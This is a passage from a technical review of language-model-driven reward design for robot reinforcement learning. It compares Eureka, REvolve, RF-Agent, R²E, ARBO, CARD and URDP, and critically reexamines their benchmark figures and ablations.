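total    = 0.5 * rotation + 0.3 * distance - 0.2 * spin
```

The variable `rot_diff` measures how far the object is from its target orientation, and `min_distance` is the distance from the nearest fingertip to the object. Raising the coefficient from 20 to 30 makes the reward fall off faster. At a `rot_diff` of 0.1, the rotation component drops from 0.14 to 0.05, so the agent must turn the object closer to its target orientation to earn much reward.

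The distance component is now an exponential. The old version added the raw distance to the reward, so the agent earned more by keeping its fingertips away from the object. The exponential reverses this, with a value near 1 when a fingertip touches the object and near 0 when all of them are far away. A search over coefficients alone could have reversed the sign if it allowed negative weights, but it could not have introduced the exponential.

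The third edit adds a component, a penalty for spinning the object too fast. Despite its name, the penalty is largest just above the speed limit of 0.5 and fades as the object spins faster. With its weight of 0.2, it subtracts about 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 but only 0.001 at 1.5. An agent can avoid the penalty by staying below the limit or by going well above it.

The search log for this task includes the same kind of penalty, with a limit of 5. The best score rose from 9.29 to 10.43 consecutive targets in the round that introduced it. Each score comes from one training run, and the later one is the best of up to 16, so part of the 12% increase may be luck. Structural edits like these also seem to become rare as a search goes on. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, later rounds mainly tune coefficients.

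### Results against human-written rewards

Eureka's main experiments used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 29 simulated tasks. Nine come with Isaac Gym and range from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. The other 20, from a benchmark called Dexterity, involve two Shadow Hands doing things such as throwing and catching an object or opening a bottle. *RF-Agent* (2026) later reran Eureka with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini because GPT-4 was expensive and no longer a mainstream choice. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses a small version of Eureka as a baseline, with GPT-6 Astra, two rounds and two candidates per round.

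For the final comparison, Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each reward function, including the human-written ones. They measured fitness at ten checkpoints in each run, took the highest value and averaged it over the five runs. Taking the highest value favours rewards with uneven learning curves. This may have helped Eureka somewhat, because on Dexterity the average curve for its rewards was less smooth than the one for human rewards.

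The abstract reports that Eureka outperformed human experts on 83% of the tasks, or 24 of 29. In the detailed results, Eureka did at least as well as the human reward on 24 tasks (all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks), so the 83% figure seems to count ties as wins.

The other headline figure is an average normalised improvement of 52%. It uses the human-normalised score,

(Eureka − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|,

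where each name stands for the fitness reached with that reward. A score of 1 equals the human reward, so the average must have been about 1.52. This does not mean that robots succeeded 52% more often. If the sparse reward leads to 10% success, the human reward to 12% and Eureka's to 36%, the score is 13, because the human reward gained so little. One of Eureka's rewards for opening a cabinet scored 11.98. To limit such outliers, Ma and colleagues set every score above 3 to 3 and every score below 0 to 0 before averaging.

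The Eureka paper also compared Eureka with the template method of Yu and colleagues. The template method had the advantage of a list of reward terms built from parts of the human rewards where possible. It did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a ball, but far worse on harder ones. Eureka was already ahead after its first round, when both methods had tried the same number of functions, so free-form code helped even before any revision.

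In a statistical analysis of the 100 final training runs per method on Dexterity, Eureka's lead over the alternatives was significant. These runs measure how much the result varies when PPO trains repeatedly on the same finished reward. They give little information about how much searches differ, because the reported reward is the best from five searches. A single search should therefore give a worse result on average.

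### Which parts of the method matter

Ma and colleagues ran the control that Song and colleagues' experiment lacked. They had GPT-4 write 32 functions from scratch and kept the best. Two rounds of Eureka, with 16 functions each, did better on both sets of tasks with the same number of training runs. This is good evidence that revising a promising function can work better than generating another fresh batch. But the test covers only the first revision, and they did not compare five rounds with 80 fresh functions. The paper calls evolution "indispensable", which is a stronger claim than this test supports.

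Removing the reward reflection, so that GPT-4 saw only the fitness at each checkpoint, lowered the average human-normalised score on the Isaac tasks by 28.6%. The loss was greater for robots with many joints, where more components can go wrong. This experiment averages over the five searches, while the others report the best of the five, so it is a fairer measure of how GPT-4 usually behaves. It does not show how much of the loss remains when a user runs several searches and keeps the best.

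Eureka performed worse with GPT-3.5. According to the main text, this version still matched or beat human rewards on most Isaac tasks, while the appendix makes a similar claim about the dexterous manipulation tasks. In either case, the method did not depend entirely on the strongest model of the time.

The kettle example comes from a further test, in which the human reward replaces GPT-4's first batch. On every Dexterity task selected for this test, starting Eureka from the human reward beat both that reward alone and ordinary Eureka, even when the human reward was poor. On a task in which two hands throw and catch an object, one revision raised success from 33% to 64%. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are worse at turning them into a reward. The kettle example fits this explanation well, since the human reward measured the right three distances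 but combined them badly.

### Rewards that disagree with human ones

Ma and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 was merely reproducing familiar rewards by calculating the Eureka reward and the human reward at every step of a training run and measuring the correlation between them. On the Isaac tasks, most correlations were weak, and they tended to be weaker on harder tasks. In a few cases the correlation was negative, but the Eureka reward trained a better policy than the human reward. Ma and colleagues interpret these cases as signs that Eureka can discover design principles that go against human intuition.

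One of the negative examples is a reward for the object-turning task, with a correlation of −0.26 and a human-normalised score of 1.45. Its code suggests a less flattering explanation. Simulators describe an orientation with a quaternion, a set of four numbers, and reversing the sign of all four gives the same orientation. The function multiplies the object's numbers by the target's and adds up the products. The sum c is 1 or −1 when the object is correctly aligned and 0 when it is half a turn away. The rotation part of the reward is exp(−0.5 · min(c, 1 − c)), which works out as follows:

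| c | Distance from the target | Rotation reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aligned | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | A third of a turn | 0.78 |
| 0 | Half a turn | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | A third of a turn | 1.28 |
| −1 | Aligned | 1.65 |

An aligned object can earn the same reward as one that is half a turn away. According to a comment in the code, the value inside the exponential should lie between 0 and 1, so GPT-4 evidently didn't intend this. The reward probably works because c = −1 is also a correct alignment and earns the most. Part of the disagreement with the human reward may therefore come from a mistake that happened to leave the task learnable. The search keeps such a function because it evaluates the trained policy, not the logic of the code.

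The cabinet reward has a correlation of −0.30 and a simpler design. Its opening component is exp(20 × opening), which reaches about 2,400 at F's success threshold. The other two components, for reaching and grasping the handle, add at most 2 in total. Once the drawer begins to move, almost all of the reward depends on opening it further.

### Pen spinning

Eureka's best-known demonstration is a simulated Shadow Hand that spins a pen between its fingers. Ma and colleagues took an existing Isaac Gym task, replaced its cube with a pen, and kept its physics settings. They split the training into two stages, an approach called curriculum learning.

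In the first stage, Eureka searched for a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and PPO used it to train a policy. In the second stage, training continued with the same reward, but the targets followed a fixed sequence of positions around a circle. The next target appeared as soon as the pen reached the current one. Reaching all of them made one complete spin, and the sequence repeated until time ran out.

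After the second stage, the hand could spin the pen many times in a row. Neither a policy trained only on the first stage nor one trained on the spinning sequence from the start could complete one spin. In the main version the pen turns parallel to the palm, but Ma and colleagues also trained variations with other axes of rotation.

People designed the two stages and the sequence of targets, while Eureka supplied the reward for turning the pen. The comparison shows that the curriculum was necessary, but not how much Eureka's reward contributed, because no policy was trained in the same two stages with a human-written reward. The claim that manual reward engineering could not previously solve such tasks rests on the lack of earlier successes.

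### What the design leaves open

In all the main experiments, PPO used learning settings that engineers had tuned for the human-written rewards, which puts Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka could test up to 400 reward functions per task against the same measure used in the final comparison, which works in its favor. Ma and colleagues don't report how many attempts the human designers made. One human reward contains several disabled lines of old code, which suggests they made at least a few.

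Nearly all the evidence comes from Isaac Gym and one implementation of PPO. The main exception is a humanoid in MuJoCo, another physics simulator, where Eureka's reward produced a forward speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the official reward. Another is a preliminary test of hopping on a real robot.

A harder problem is that Eureka uses the same F to select reward functions and to measure the final result. Training five new policies guards against a search that picked a function because of one lucky run, but not against flaws in F, because a candidate that exploits such a flaw scores well both times. For the Isaac humanoid, F measures only forward progress. The environment also provides weights for staying upright, saving energy and keeping joints away from their limits, so its human-written reward was probably meant to produce more than speed. Comparing rewards on F ignores those other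 goals. Ma and colleagues also tried a version in which a person's comments replace the training statistics.

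## Keeping a population of reward functions

In Eureka, GPT-4 revises only the winner of the latest round. If that winner scores 0.55 and the previous round's winner scored 0.70, the next 16 candidates are all revisions of the weaker function, and the prompt doesn't include the stronger one. Only four of a search's 80 candidates appear in a later prompt.

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *R²E* that keeping only the best reward function from each round makes searches get worse from one round to the next. According to *REvolve*, discarding the rest also wastes training runs and can trap the search in one type of design. Both systems keep a population, so a good reward function can become a parent again in any later round.

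### Parents, crossover and islands

In each generation, an evolutionary algorithm picks some members of the population as parents, makes children from them, scores the children and selects which ones join the population. Mutation edits one parent, and crossover combines parts of two. Many algorithms also divide the population into islands that breed separately, which stops one successful design from taking over the whole population at once. Occasionally a member migrates to another island, which introduces its components there.

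Niekum's genetic programming made such edits at random. A language model reads the parents and the feedback on them, so it can choose a component that seems to need work. Crossover suits reward code because most generated rewards are sums of named components, and a component can move from one sum to another. But its weight may not fit the new sum. For example, the speed component from Eureka's humanoid search rose above 200, so it would dominate a reward whose other terms lie between 0 and 1.

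*REvolve* objects to calling Eureka evolutionary, based on a textbook definition that requires a population and the full set of operators. Chang and colleagues criticise Eureka's memory but still call Eureka a landmark of evolutionary reward design. The dispute is mostly about terminology. Evolution strategies, an old branch of the field, include a scheme called (1, λ), in which one parent has λ children and the best child replaces the parent even if it is worse. With λ = 16, this is very close to Eureka's loop.

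Discarding the parent after each round has one advantage when scores are noisy. If a reward function scores well only because of a lucky training run, it guides Eureka for just one round, but in a population it can remain a favoured parent for the rest of the search. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether keeping reward functions for longer helps.

### How REvolve works

REvolve follows the textbook closely. Its main version uses people's judgements of the trained policies as the fitness, and an automatic version, REvolve Auto, uses a formula. The search itself is the same in both:

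1. GPT-4 Turbo writes 16 reward functions. The system trains a policy on each, scores it and places the function at random on one of 13 islands.
2. For each of 16 children, the system chooses mutation or crossover with equal probability.
3. It picks an island, favouring those with a high average fitness. Within that island it picks one parent for mutation or two for crossover, again favouring high fitness.
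4. GPT-4 receives the parents and the feedback on them. It either changes a single component or combines the best components of both parents.
5. The system trains and scores the child. The child joins the island if its fitness is at least the island's average.

Functions occasionally migrate between islands. The search runs for seven generations, and the policy with the highest fitness is the result.

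For example, suppose the system picks one of two islands with probability proportional to its average fitness, then picks a parent from that island with probability proportional to the parent's fitness. If island A has an average fitness of 0.6 and island B has 0.4, the system picks A 60% of the time. If A holds two functions with fitness 0.9 and 0.3, the better one has a 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75% chance of being picked once A is chosen, and a 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% chance overall.

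| Reward function | Fitness | Island average | Chance of becoming the parent in a mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 45% |
| A2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 15% |
| B1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 17% |
| B2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 13% |
| B3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 10% |

If these five functions were Eureka's latest batch, it would revise A1 every time. Here, the other four receive more than half of the mutations. A2 is mutated more often than B3, although the two have the same fitness, because A2 is on the better island.

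Now suppose a child scores 0.5. It is discarded on island A, where it falls below the average, but it joins island B and raises the average there from 0.4 to 0.425. Because a child joins only if it scores at least the island's average, the average never falls as children join. *REvolve* compares children with the average rather than the best member to preserve variety.

With the published settings, the islands are very small. If 16 functions land at random on 13 islands, three or four islands start empty, about five hold a single function, and only four or five hold the two or more functions that crossover needs. Li and colleagues later ran REvolve's released code, and their paper, *Beyond Scripted Search*, describes a simpler arrangement in which the system draws parents by rank from one archive of at most 13 functions.

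The fairest test of the search method compares REvolve Auto with a version of Eureka that receives the same automatic feedback and trains the same number of candidates. REvolve Auto reached a higher fitness on all three tasks, which were driving a simulated car, making a humanoid run and opening a door with a robot hand. A new group of people then compared videos of the final policies. Their ratings imply that a viewer would prefer the REvolve Auto policy to the Eureka policy about 66% of the time for driving and 61% for the other two tasks.

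In a further test on driving, mutation and crossover together did best, followed by crossover alone and then mutation alone. All of these results come from only two seeds. One generation of the driving task took about 50 hours on 16 Nvidia A100 processors, so a full search took two weeks.

### What later systems remember

Four later systems differ in the records they keep and in how they choose what to show the language model. *R⋆* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) separates the structure of a reward from its numbers. (The name is unrelated to R*, the best reward function in the definition of the search problem.) *RF-Agent* arranges its reward functions in a tree. R²E gives the language model three roles that share a small pool. ARBO, the system in *Beyond Scripted Search*, lets the language model look through the whole record itself.

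| System | What it remembers | What the model sees when it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | The best function so far, for the final answer | The latest round's winner |
| REvolve | Functions that reached their island's average | One or two parents, drawn by fitness |
| R⋆ | A population of functions | The best function, or two parents drawn by rank |
| RF-Agent | Every function, with its ancestors | A promising node and functions from elsewhere in the tree |
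| R²E | The five best functions | One or two of the five, depending on the role |
| ARBO | Every function, score, training curve and error | Whatever it chooses to look up |

A reward with the right components but the wrong weights may train a useless policy, and a search that scores only the whole program will discard its structure too. To avoid this, R⋆ alternates between evolving the structure and adjusting the parameters. In the reimplementation by Li and colleagues, each generation has 12 children made by improving, extending or pruning the best function, and four made by exchanging whole modules between two parents. Five critics supplied by the language model then compare examples of behaviour, and the system adjusts the reward's parameters to agree with their preferences. The abstract reports better results than strong baselines and human-written rewards on a range of robot tasks.

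A memory can store statistics about variables instead of whole functions. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) keeps a table of how often earlier rewards used each of the environment's variables and how often those rewards succeeded. The model can use the table to find variables it has neglected, which are hard to identify from one or two parent functions.

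### Searching a tree of revisions

In *RF-Agent*, each node of the tree is a reward function, together with the reasoning behind it and its training results. The children of a node are revisions of it. The system uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games, to decide which branch to extend. It starts at the top and moves at each step to the child with the highest value of

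(Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min) + λ · (√(2 · ln(N_parent + 1) / N_child) + v).

Q reflects the fitness of a node and its descendants, and the first term rescales it to between 0 and 1. N counts visits, so the square root is large for branches the search has rarely visited. The weight λ shrinks as the search goes on. The symbol v comes from the language model's forecast of how well the reward will work.

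Suppose one branch has the highest Q and eight visits, while another has a rescaled Q of 0.7 and one visit. Leaving out v and taking λ = 0.4, their values are 1.30 and 1.56, so the search picks the second branch. At λ = 0.1 they are 1.08 and 0.91, and it picks the first. Li and colleagues lowered λ from 0.4 to 0.1 when they ran RF-Agent. After each training run, the Q of every node on the path moves towards the Q of its best child, so a mediocre function is more likely to be selected once one of its revisions does well. REvolve does not do this, and its parents keep the scores of their own policies.

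The language model then makes one of five kinds of revision:

- It adds, removes or changes a component.
- It adjusts only the weights.
- It combines the function with high scorers from anywhere in the tree.
- It reads the chain of revisions that led to the function and works out which changes helped.
- It writes a function with a different structure from several others chosen at random.

The search uses the forecast v because early candidates on hard tasks often all score close to zero, so Q gives no basis for choosing between them. To produce v, the language model has to judge reward code without a training run, and it has no reliable way to check that judgment. A bad forecast does limited damage, since v only affects which branch the search extends, its weight falls along with λ, and the final choice is still based on fitness.

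*RF-Agent* tested the parts of its method on three tasks with GPT-4o mini. Replacing the selection rule with a greedy one, or with a fixed order of visiting the nodes, made results much worse on at least one task. Replacing all five kinds of revision with a plain request to improve the parent also hurt results substantially.

### Three roles and a pool of five

Chang and colleagues argue that sampling the same prompt many times produces variety only by chance. R²E therefore uses three prompts. With the Explorer prompt, the language model gets the best function and one other from the pool, and must write a function that behaves differently. With the Guardian prompt, it gets only the best function and makes cautious changes, such as rescaling a component that dominates the sum. With the Evolver prompt, it combines the best function with another from the pool and adds one to three small mutations.

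A first round of 16 functions without roles fills a pool of five. Over the next four rounds, also with 16 candidates each, the mix changes from 12 Explorers, two Guardians and two Evolvers to eight Guardians, eight Evolvers and no Explorers. A new function enters the pool if it beats the worst one there, which it replaces. This rule is stricter than REvolve's, and there is no separate island where weaker designs can survive.

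The roles produce very different candidates. On a task in which a robot hand turns an object, the Explorer's functions scored 4.9 on average, the Guardian's 18.8 and the Evolver's 17.7, while the human-written reward scored 11.4. The Explorer's average understates its value, because the Explorer supplies designs that the other roles improve.

Chang and colleagues show this with a task in which two hands must lift a pot by its handles. None of the first 16 reward functions led to any success, and the code of one suggests why. It gave up to 0.5 points per time step for keeping the pot still, wherever the pot was. Lifting the pot at half a metre per second reduced that reward to about 0.18. The term for bringing the pot to its goal was worth only 0.013 at a distance of 50 cm, so the agent lost reward by starting to lift.

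The Explorer restricted the stillness bonus to the last 20 cm. It also made the goal term fade more slowly, so that it was worth 0.16 at 50 cm, and added a bonus for upward movement. The Guardian kept this structure and made the goal term fade even more slowly. In the final step, the Evolver took a condition on the pot's height from a second parent.

It also inherited a mistake. One component is supposed to discourage unnecessary hand movement, but its `hand_movement` variable is the distance between the hands and the handles, which other components already reward. Crossover can pass on a useless component as easily as a useful one, because a parent's score doesn't show which components contributed to it.

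In a clearer test of the pool's value, Chang and colleagues removed it and showed the model only the previous round's best function, as Eureka does. Performance fell on both tasks tested, running with a four-legged "ant" and turning an object with the Shadow Hand. This directly supports the objection to Eureka's short memory, although only within R²E and on two tasks.

In a separate test with the number of candidates fixed, a pool of five did best on all four tasks. When the task was pulling the cap off a pen, the success rate was 82% with a pool of three, 90% with five and 56% with 16. Weak functions survive longer in a pool of 16 and take up more of the parent slots, which is a drawback of the variety REvolve tries to protect.

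Another way to protect variety is to compare functions only with similar ones. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) evolve the reward together with the agent's observations, the variables that the policy receives as input. They sort candidates into a grid by the number of observations and the length of the reward code, and keep the best in each cell. Their experiments also show that no population of reward functions is enough if the agent's inputs make the task too hard to learn. On two grid-world puzzles, searching over rewards alone led to success rates of 19% and 1%, while searching over rewards and observations together led to 99% and 85%.

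### Letting the language model read the whole log

All of these systems use a fixed rule to choose which earlier functions the model sees. Li and colleagues measured how much such a rule leaves out in runs of a tree search like RF-Agent's on seven two-handed tasks. Of 684 candidates, 77% neither improved the best score nor appeared in a later prompt, so the model had no chance to learn from most of the failures. The training runs were not necessarily wasted, since many bad candidates may contain no useful information.

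ARBO removes the rule. The language model works in a folder, which it searches and reads through a command line. It makes many calls before it submits a batch of new functions. The folder holds the environment's code, a log of every candidate, and the model's own notes. The log lists each candidate's code, score, training curves for every component, and any error message. Each round, the model rewrites its notes with a diagnosis and a plan. It cannot change the log or start a training run, so it can raise a score only by writing a better reward function.

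Li and colleagues kept one fixed rule, a schedule for trying new designs, because they expected that the model would otherwise keep refining its best function. Under this schedule, the model tries new designs for the first five rounds and then extends the best one. After 20 rounds without an improvement, it returns to new designs for up to five rounds.

Li and colleagues tested which parts matter by removing or replacing them on one task from each of four fields. On average, this eliminated 6% of ARBO's gain over a reference score for traffic lights, 19% for walking robots, 35% for two-handed manipulation and 58% for running a power grid. On every task, removing the log reduced the gain more than removing the notes. Letting an automatic search tool choose the log entries also reduced the gain, though usually by less than removing the log. These comparisons are better evidence for the value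 of old failures than the 77% figure.

The schedule mattered most on the power grid, where feedback is sparse. An ordinary coding agent with the same model and number of training runs, but without ARBO's files and schedule, lost most of the gain there. On traffic lights, the agent did as well as the full ARBO system. ARBO also depends on a capable model. With MiniMax-Text-01, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering, ARBO achieved almost no gain.

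### How large the gains are

Chang and colleagues compared four systems on six Isaac Gym tasks. Each system used the language model Qwen3-Max and could test 80 candidates. R²E's published average human-normalised score is much higher than Eureka's, mostly because of one task.

| | Eureka | REvolve | RF-Agent | R²E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published average | 1.46 | 1.85 | 2.15 | 2.49 |
| Average recalculated from the results for each task | 1.46 | 1.97 | 2.15 | 2.49 |
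| Opening a cabinet | 3.10 | 5.87 | 6.63 | 8.13 |
| Average of the other five tasks | 1.13 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.36 |
| Average with each task capped at 3 | 1.44 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.64 |

On the cabinet task, the human-written reward scored only 0.123 and the sparse reward scored zero. The normalised score therefore divides by 0.123, which turns R²E's perfect result of 1 into 8.13. Leaving out this task doesn't change the order of the four systems, but it shrinks R²E's lead over Eureka from about 1.03 to 0.23. Ma and colleagues capped such scores at 3 when they evaluated Eureka, and applying the same cap here has a similar effect. The published average for REvolve is also lower than the true average of the results it summarises.

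R²E had the best mean on all six tasks, but some of the margins are small compared with the spread between training runs. On the Shadow Hand task, for example, R²E scored 8.96 with a standard deviation of 1.42, and REvolve scored 8.16 with a standard deviation of 1.66.

The cabinet task also distorts the averages in *RF-Agent*, which cover these six tasks and a running humanoid. With GPT-4o, the published averages are 2.00 for Eureka, 2.03 for REvolve and 2.68 for RF-Agent. Without the cabinet, they are 1.19, 1.11 and 1.34. With the weaker GPT-4o mini, RF-Agent keeps a larger lead when the cabinet is excluded, averaging 1.25 compared with 0.83 for Eureka and 0.88 for REvolve. A careful search may therefore matter more when the model's individual proposals are worse. REvolve's published average with GPT-4o mini is again too low, at 0.67, since its results for the seven tasks average about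 1.06.

Li and colleagues compared ARBO with five other systems on ten two-handed tasks. Each system used the model MiniMax-M2.7 and could test 128 candidates.

| System | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| ARBO | 91.8% |
| Eureka | 79.2% |
| ShinkaEvolve, a general system for evolving programs | 74.1% |
| RF-Agent | 70.7% |
| REvolve | 65.5% |
| R⋆ | 64.0% |

ARBO's headline gain of 29.9% is over the average of its five rivals, and its gain over Eureka, the best of them, is 16%. The largest gap was on a task that involved grasping and placing an object, where ARBO reached 98% and Eureka, its closest rival, 53%. This is also the manipulation task on which Li and colleagues tested ARBO's parts, so the 35% loss may not be typical of the other nine.

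The results outside manipulation vary more. On the power grid, ARBO scored 192.8% above the rivals' average and completed more of the 16 four-week scenarios than any rival. ShinkaEvolve was the only rival to complete any. On traffic lights, ARBO's final gain was slightly below the rivals' average.

An equal budget here means an equal number of training runs. For each candidate, ARBO used about 177,000 input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and 22,000 output tokens, whereas Eureka used 3,900 and 3,500. The extra tokens may still be worthwhile, since training one policy on these tasks took between 23 minutes and more than two hours on average. The success rates are also the best found in up to 128 training runs that all used the same seed, so one lucky run can set the reported rate. Jaswal and colleagues addressed this by scoring each candidate on three seeds and retraining the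 winner on ten.

### Whether the newer methods beat Eureka

Each of these papers reports its own runs of competing methods, and developers know best how to get good results from their own system. They have less reason to favour one competitor over another, so the newer papers can serve as outside tests of the older methods. The table below leaves out the cabinet task and developers' scores for their own systems.

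| Tests run by the developers of | Language model | Measure | Eureka | REvolve | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-Agent | GPT-4o mini | Human-normalised score | 0.83 | 0.88 | – |
| RF-Agent | GPT-4o | Human-normalised score | 1.19 | 1.11 | – |
| R²E | Qwen3-Max | Human-normalised score | 1.13 | 1.19 | 1.26 |
| ARBO | MiniMax-M2.7 | Success rate | 79% | 66% | 71% |

These tests don't confirm that REvolve's population beats Eureka's single parent. Three of the four comparisons are close, and Eureka clearly wins the fourth. REvolve's own experiments used different tasks and learning algorithms, so its advantage there may be real but not carry over to these tests. The evidence on RF-Agent is mixed. Its developers report that RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded the human reward's success rate on grasping and placing an object and on stacking blocks, while Eureka reached less than half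 that rate. When Li and colleagues ran the same two tasks, Eureka reached 53% on each, and RF-Agent reached 37% and 17%.

The choice of language model may explain part of this reversal, but the settings differed too. Li and colleagues ran Eureka with four candidates per round, not 16, which turns 128 candidates into 32 rounds of feedback. Chang and colleagues' tests of R²E suggest that extra rounds are valuable:

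| Rounds × candidates per round | Total | Ant: running score | Robot hand: turning score | Pen cap: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 16 | 48 | 5.76 | 20.6 | 65% |
| 5 × 8 | 40 | 6.57 | 20.9 | 75% |
| 5 × 16 | 80 | 7.26 | 23.4 | 90% |

Five rounds of eight candidates did better than three rounds of 16 on all three tasks, with fewer training runs. If the same holds for Eureka, using many small rounds could make up for much of what it discards, and comparisons that fix its batch at 16 would understate its performance. Many small rounds take longer in total, however, because the system can train the candidates within a round in parallel but must finish each round before starting the next.

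## Testing reward functions without a full training run each time

ARBO and the population methods are designed to get more information from each training run. Skipping some of the runs can also reduce the compute needed for reward search. Each candidate normally needs its own run, so the total compute is roughly the number of candidates multiplied by the compute for one run.

Sun and colleagues timed these runs on a single consumer graphics card. Training took half an hour for a robot arm that presses a handle, 2.1 hours for opening a cabinet drawer and 4.1 hours for pushing a chair. Training 80 candidates for the drawer task, the number in one Eureka search, would take 80 × 2.1 = 168 hours, or one week. A filter that rejects half of the candidates before training would save 84 hours.

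The filter can also reject the best candidate. If that candidate would have reached 90% success and the runner-up reaches 70%, the final success rate is 20 percentage points lower than it could have been. The search can't detect this loss because it never trains a policy on the rejected function.

Such mistakes add up over several rounds because each round starts from the winner of the previous one. Suppose again that each candidate has a 5% chance of beating the current best. The table compares five-round searches with filters that reject about half of the candidates.

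| Share of improvements the filter keeps | Written per round | Trained per round | Hours in total | Chance of training on an improvement in a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 16 | 16 | 168 | 56% |
| 90% | 16 | 8 | 84 | 52% |
| 50% | 16 | 8 | 84 | 33% |
| 90% | 32 | 16 | 168 | 77% |
| 50% | 32 | 16 | 168 | 56% |

A filter that keeps 90% of the improvements is very useful, especially if the saved hours are used to test more candidates, but one that keeps only half of them is no better than choosing at random and gains nothing for the same number of hours.

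### Ranking recorded attempts

CARD, the system built by Sun and colleagues, has two parts. The Coder is GPT-4, which writes the reward functions. The Evaluator is an ordinary program that tests them without calling a language model. The search works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes a reward function. If the code fails to run, the system discards it and asks again, up to ten times.
2. The Evaluator trains a policy, saves 100 of its attempts at the task, and reports the training statistics and details of the attempts with the highest and lowest returns.
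3. GPT-4 rewrites the function.
4. The Evaluator uses the new function to recalculate the rewards for the saved attempts, which needs no simulation.
5. If the successful attempts rank above the failed ones, the Evaluator trains a new policy. Otherwise it skips the training and sends GPT-4 the share of correct rankings, with one success and one failure as examples.

In its strict form, the test requires that

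min g(τ) over successful attempts > max g(τ) over failed attempts,

where g(τ) = (1/|τ|) Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) is the average reward per step of attempt τ, with later steps discounted. The average matters because an attempt usually ends when it succeeds, so a failed attempt has more steps in which to collect reward. In practice, CARD accepts a function if more than 80% of the rankings are correct.

The test saves little in the published experiments. They use only two rewrites, and the first function always needs a training run because there are no saved attempts yet. The search can therefore skip at most one run, and Sun and colleagues don't report how often it did. Most of the saving over Eureka comes from writing three functions instead of the 96 they count for Eureka. CARD used about 14,000 tokens per task and Eureka about 663,000.

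Sun and colleagues tested CARD on 12 robot tasks from MetaWorld and ManiSkill2. They report that it matched or beat Eureka and Text2Reward on all of them, with a clear lead on sweeping a puck into a hole. They present the results as learning curves over five seeds, without a table of final success rates, so small differences are hard to judge.

The log of one search raises doubts about the test. The robot had to lift a cube, and the reward combined penalties for large actions and for distance from the cube with bonuses for gripping and raising it. The function did not pass because an attempt labelled as a success averaged −1.64 per step, lower than the −0.17 of a failed one. GPT-4 then halved both penalties and multiplied the height bonus by five, and the return of the attempt labelled as a success went from −170.08 to −85.04. An exact halving is possible only if both bonuses were zero throughout.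 The robot therefore never gripped or raised the cube, so either the label or the log is probably wrong.

The new function also failed the test. But Sun and colleagues print the same function as an example of CARD's result on this task, where they report good performance. If the example is typical, a reward function that works failed the test.

### Skipping duplicates and tuning the numbers separately

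The Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process (URDP) of Yang and colleagues looks for repetition within a batch. The language model writes K = 16 reward functions, and the system gives each component r an uncertainty score:

U(r) = 1 − (1/K) Σᵢ u(max(S_text, S_semantic) − 0.95).

S_text measures how much text r shares with the components of sample i, and S_semantic measures how close they are in meaning. The step function u is 1 when either score exceeds 0.95 and 0 otherwise. A component with a match in 12 of the 16 samples has an uncertainty of 0.25, and one with a single match has 0.94.

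The system then compares whole functions in the same way, groups near-identical ones and trains on one chosen at random from each group. In one batch for the simulated "ant", two functions rewarded forward speed and penalised large actions with the same weights, differing mainly in variable names. Both scored 2.012, so training on both wasted a run. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), on rewards for a racing game, also finds little variety among generated rewards. After weight tuning, their average correlation with the best one was nearly 1.

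This filter removes copies without assessing quality, which makes it safer than a test meant to predict success. But it can still wrongly remove a function, because two functions of 1,000 characters that differ only in a minus sign share 99.9% of their text, even though one may reward what the other penalises.

For the numbers in a reward function, URDP uses Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model predicts the score for each setting of the coefficients and how uncertain that prediction is. The system trains a policy with the most promising setting, adds the result to the model and repeats. It chooses the setting θ that maximises

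EI(θ) · exp(−Σⱼ U(rⱼ)(θⱼ − θⱼ*)²),

where EI is the expected improvement over the best score so far and θ* is the setting that achieved it. Moving one coefficient by 1 multiplies the expected improvement by 0.41 if the component's uncertainty is 0.9, but by 0.90 if it is 0.1. The search therefore stays closer to known values for unusual components.

Each of these steps needs a training run, and some of the apparent gains may be luck. In one example, tuning raised the human-normalised score for turning an object with the Shadow Hand from 0.93 to 1.17. Only one of the two adjusted constants affects the reward, and it went from 1 to 1.11. At an error of one radian, this lowers the orientation term from 0.37 to 0.33, which is a small change next to the function's bonus of 100 for reaching the target. The 25% gain is more likely to have come from a different random seed than from the tuning.

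Yang and colleagues compared the methods on 35 tasks, both by the number of training runs each needed to reach its best score and by the score after equal numbers of runs:

| Benchmark | Runs to best score: Eureka | Runs to best score: URDP | Equal runs: Text2Reward | Equal runs: Eureka | Equal runs: URDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym (human-normalised score) | 69 | 40 | 1.55 | 1.61 | 3.42 |
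| Dexterity (success) | 80 | 58 | 45% | 47% | 68% |
| ManiSkill2 (success) | 99 | 32 | 55% | 45% | 79% |

The paper reports that URDP needs 52.4% as many runs as Eureka, but the figure is about 60% when each of the 35 tasks has equal weight. On Isaac Gym, the cabinet task inflates the average score. Without it, the average scores are 1.65 for URDP and 1.20 for Eureka.

Comparing URDP and Eureka after the same number of training runs stops Eureka before it reaches its best result. On a cube-lifting task, URDP reached 91% after 15 runs, when Eureka was at 36%, but Eureka also reached 91% after 96 runs. This is stronger evidence that URDP searches faster than that it finds a better final reward.

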